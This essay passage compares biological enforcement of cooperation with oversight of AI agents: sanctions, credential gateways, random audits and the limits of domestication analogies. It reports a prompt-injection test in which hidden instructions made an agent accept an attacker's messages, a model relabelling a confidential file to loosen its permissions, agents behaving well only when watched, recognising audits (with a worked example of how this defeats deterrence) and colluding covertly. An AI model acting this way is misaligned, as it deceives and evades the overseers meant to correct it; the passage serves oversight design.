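Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose a "governance graph", a public set of rules that gives each agent a status and lists what it may do at that status. The simplest version has two statuses, active and suspended, so a minor pricing anomaly can lead to the same penalty as deliberate market manipulation. More detailed versions, like the one in their market experiment, add warnings, fines and ways to regain full status. Adding statuses allows fairer penalties but makes the rules harder to set correctly and harder for agents to understand.

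This makes an agent's abilities depend on compliance, but it is still a sanction because a monitor must detect the violation before the agent's status changes. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say that the penalty must exceed the largest gain from breaking the rules, but it must be even larger if the monitor misses some violations.

A closer counterpart would make the compliant route the only way to get something the agent needs. For example, a company could keep the passwords for its tools inside a gateway that logs every use. An agent that avoided the log would also lose the tools, whether or not anyone noticed. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest that agents obtain shared resources through a system that sets prices or quotas. Neither arrangement stops an agent from misusing a tool while the gateway logs it, just as the link to Nuh doesn't stop a cell from losing only its protease gene.

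In simulations by dos Santos and colleagues, cheaters escaped a genetic link by first gaining separate control of the private good. An AI agent could do the same by finding another source of passwords, computing power or money. Reid and colleagues describe a test in which the security company Zenity Labs used hidden instructions to make an agent open a new chat connection, through which it accepted messages from an attacker's account. The agent's owner could break the link more easily by running the model somewhere else.

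An agent may also break the link by changing the record that controls its access. One model in Abdullah X's experiment got past the changeable record by relabelling the confidential file, which loosened the file's visible permission. A permanent record prevents this.

These proposals all place the link outside the model. Developers could try to train a model so that removing its compliance also damaged its abilities, which would be closer to pleiotropy. But anyone able to retrain the model could try to separate the two. People can look for a way around a link on purpose, without having to wait for the right mutations as bacteria do. External links should therefore work best inside a single organisation that controls the model, the tools and the records.

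### Agents that behave well only when watched

Restraint that depends on enforcement can disappear when enforcement stops, and this often happens in honeybee colonies that lose their queen. An AI agent might likewise follow the rules only when it expects someone to judge its behaviour. Unlike a bee, it could decide whether to follow them separately for each task.

Reid and colleagues recommend looking for such agents by giving an agent the same task several times and changing only what it reads about supervision. The agent might read about an evaluation in one version and read that nobody is monitoring in another. A difference in behaviour would reveal the problem. Finding no difference is less informative, because the agent may have recognised every version as a test.

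Random audits help only if agents can't recognise them. Suppose the penalty for cheating is five times the gain, so an agent benefits on average from cheating whenever its chance of getting caught is below 20%. If an overseer audits 30% of tasks and catches 90% of the cheating in them, that chance is 27%, which is enough to deter the agent. But suppose the agent can recognise half of the audits and behaves well during those. In the remaining tasks, its chance of getting caught is only about 16%, so it benefits from cheating. The audit results would also understate how often it cheats.

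Punishing the cheating that a monitor detects can favour cheating that it misses, such as the disguised eggs of anarchistic honeybees. Reid and colleagues warn that if developers train agents against signs of open collusion, the agents may learn to collude without communicating or to hide their messages. An overseer can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training, so that agents cannot adapt to them.

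### What designers can do that evolution can't

The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks comparisons with wild evolution give a misleading picture of AI. Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that competition between developers could make the most influential AI agents selfish. Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, and that selection under human direction need not produce the drives of wild animals. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry offers domestication as a better analogy, since people bred dogs to be friendly and obedient. But he accepts in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection can produce selfish and aggressive behaviour in software too.

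Designers can inspect and rewrite an agent, which strengthens the case against biological analogies. A legume has to penalise each new generation of poor strains, but a developer that finds a fault can correct it and replace every copy under its control, which is better than punishing the agent. The developer can also test a model before release, whereas evolution acts on a mutant only after it appears.

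Inspection is still unreliable. Idowu and colleagues note that even full access to a model's inner workings may not reveal why it acted as it did. One part of a network can also serve several unrelated purposes, so removing a part that seems to support collusion might damage useful abilities.

Domestication also depends on what the breeder wants. If a seller's agent raises profits by colluding, the seller has a reason to keep and copy it. Human selection would then spread the behaviour an overseer wants to remove. Developers also can't update copies that other people run on their own computers.

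Biology is therefore a poor guide when one developer controls every copy of an agent and wants the cheating to stop. It is more useful when agents belong to many owners who choose them for their own benefit, because no one can modify every agent. An overseer has to change what owners gain by choosing a cheater.

The verdicts in this table are inferences from the biology and the early work on AI agents, not the results of a direct comparison.

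| Mechanism | Condition that made it work in biology | Counterpart for AI agents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The host can measure performance, controls vital supplies and gains by cutting them | A platform limits tools, access or payment | Most promising, if penalties reach the owner and returning is expensive |
| Policing | Group members can recognise cheating and benefit from stopping it | Agents report or monitor each other | Useful as a source of reports, but risky as the only enforcement, especially among copies of one model |
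| Metabolic constraint | Losing the cooperative trait also removes a private benefit, and mutations rarely separate them | Essential tools work only through a gateway that enforces the rules | Promising within one organisation, but weak where owners can get the tools elsewhere |
| Partner choice | Individuals have reliable information about past behaviour | Agents choose partners by reputation | Unreliable on open registries until ratings require proof of a real transaction |
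| Metabolic prudence | Cooperating costs little, so cheating gains little | Platforms cap payments and hold money until someone checks the work | Useful even when identities are cheap, but it limits honest business too |
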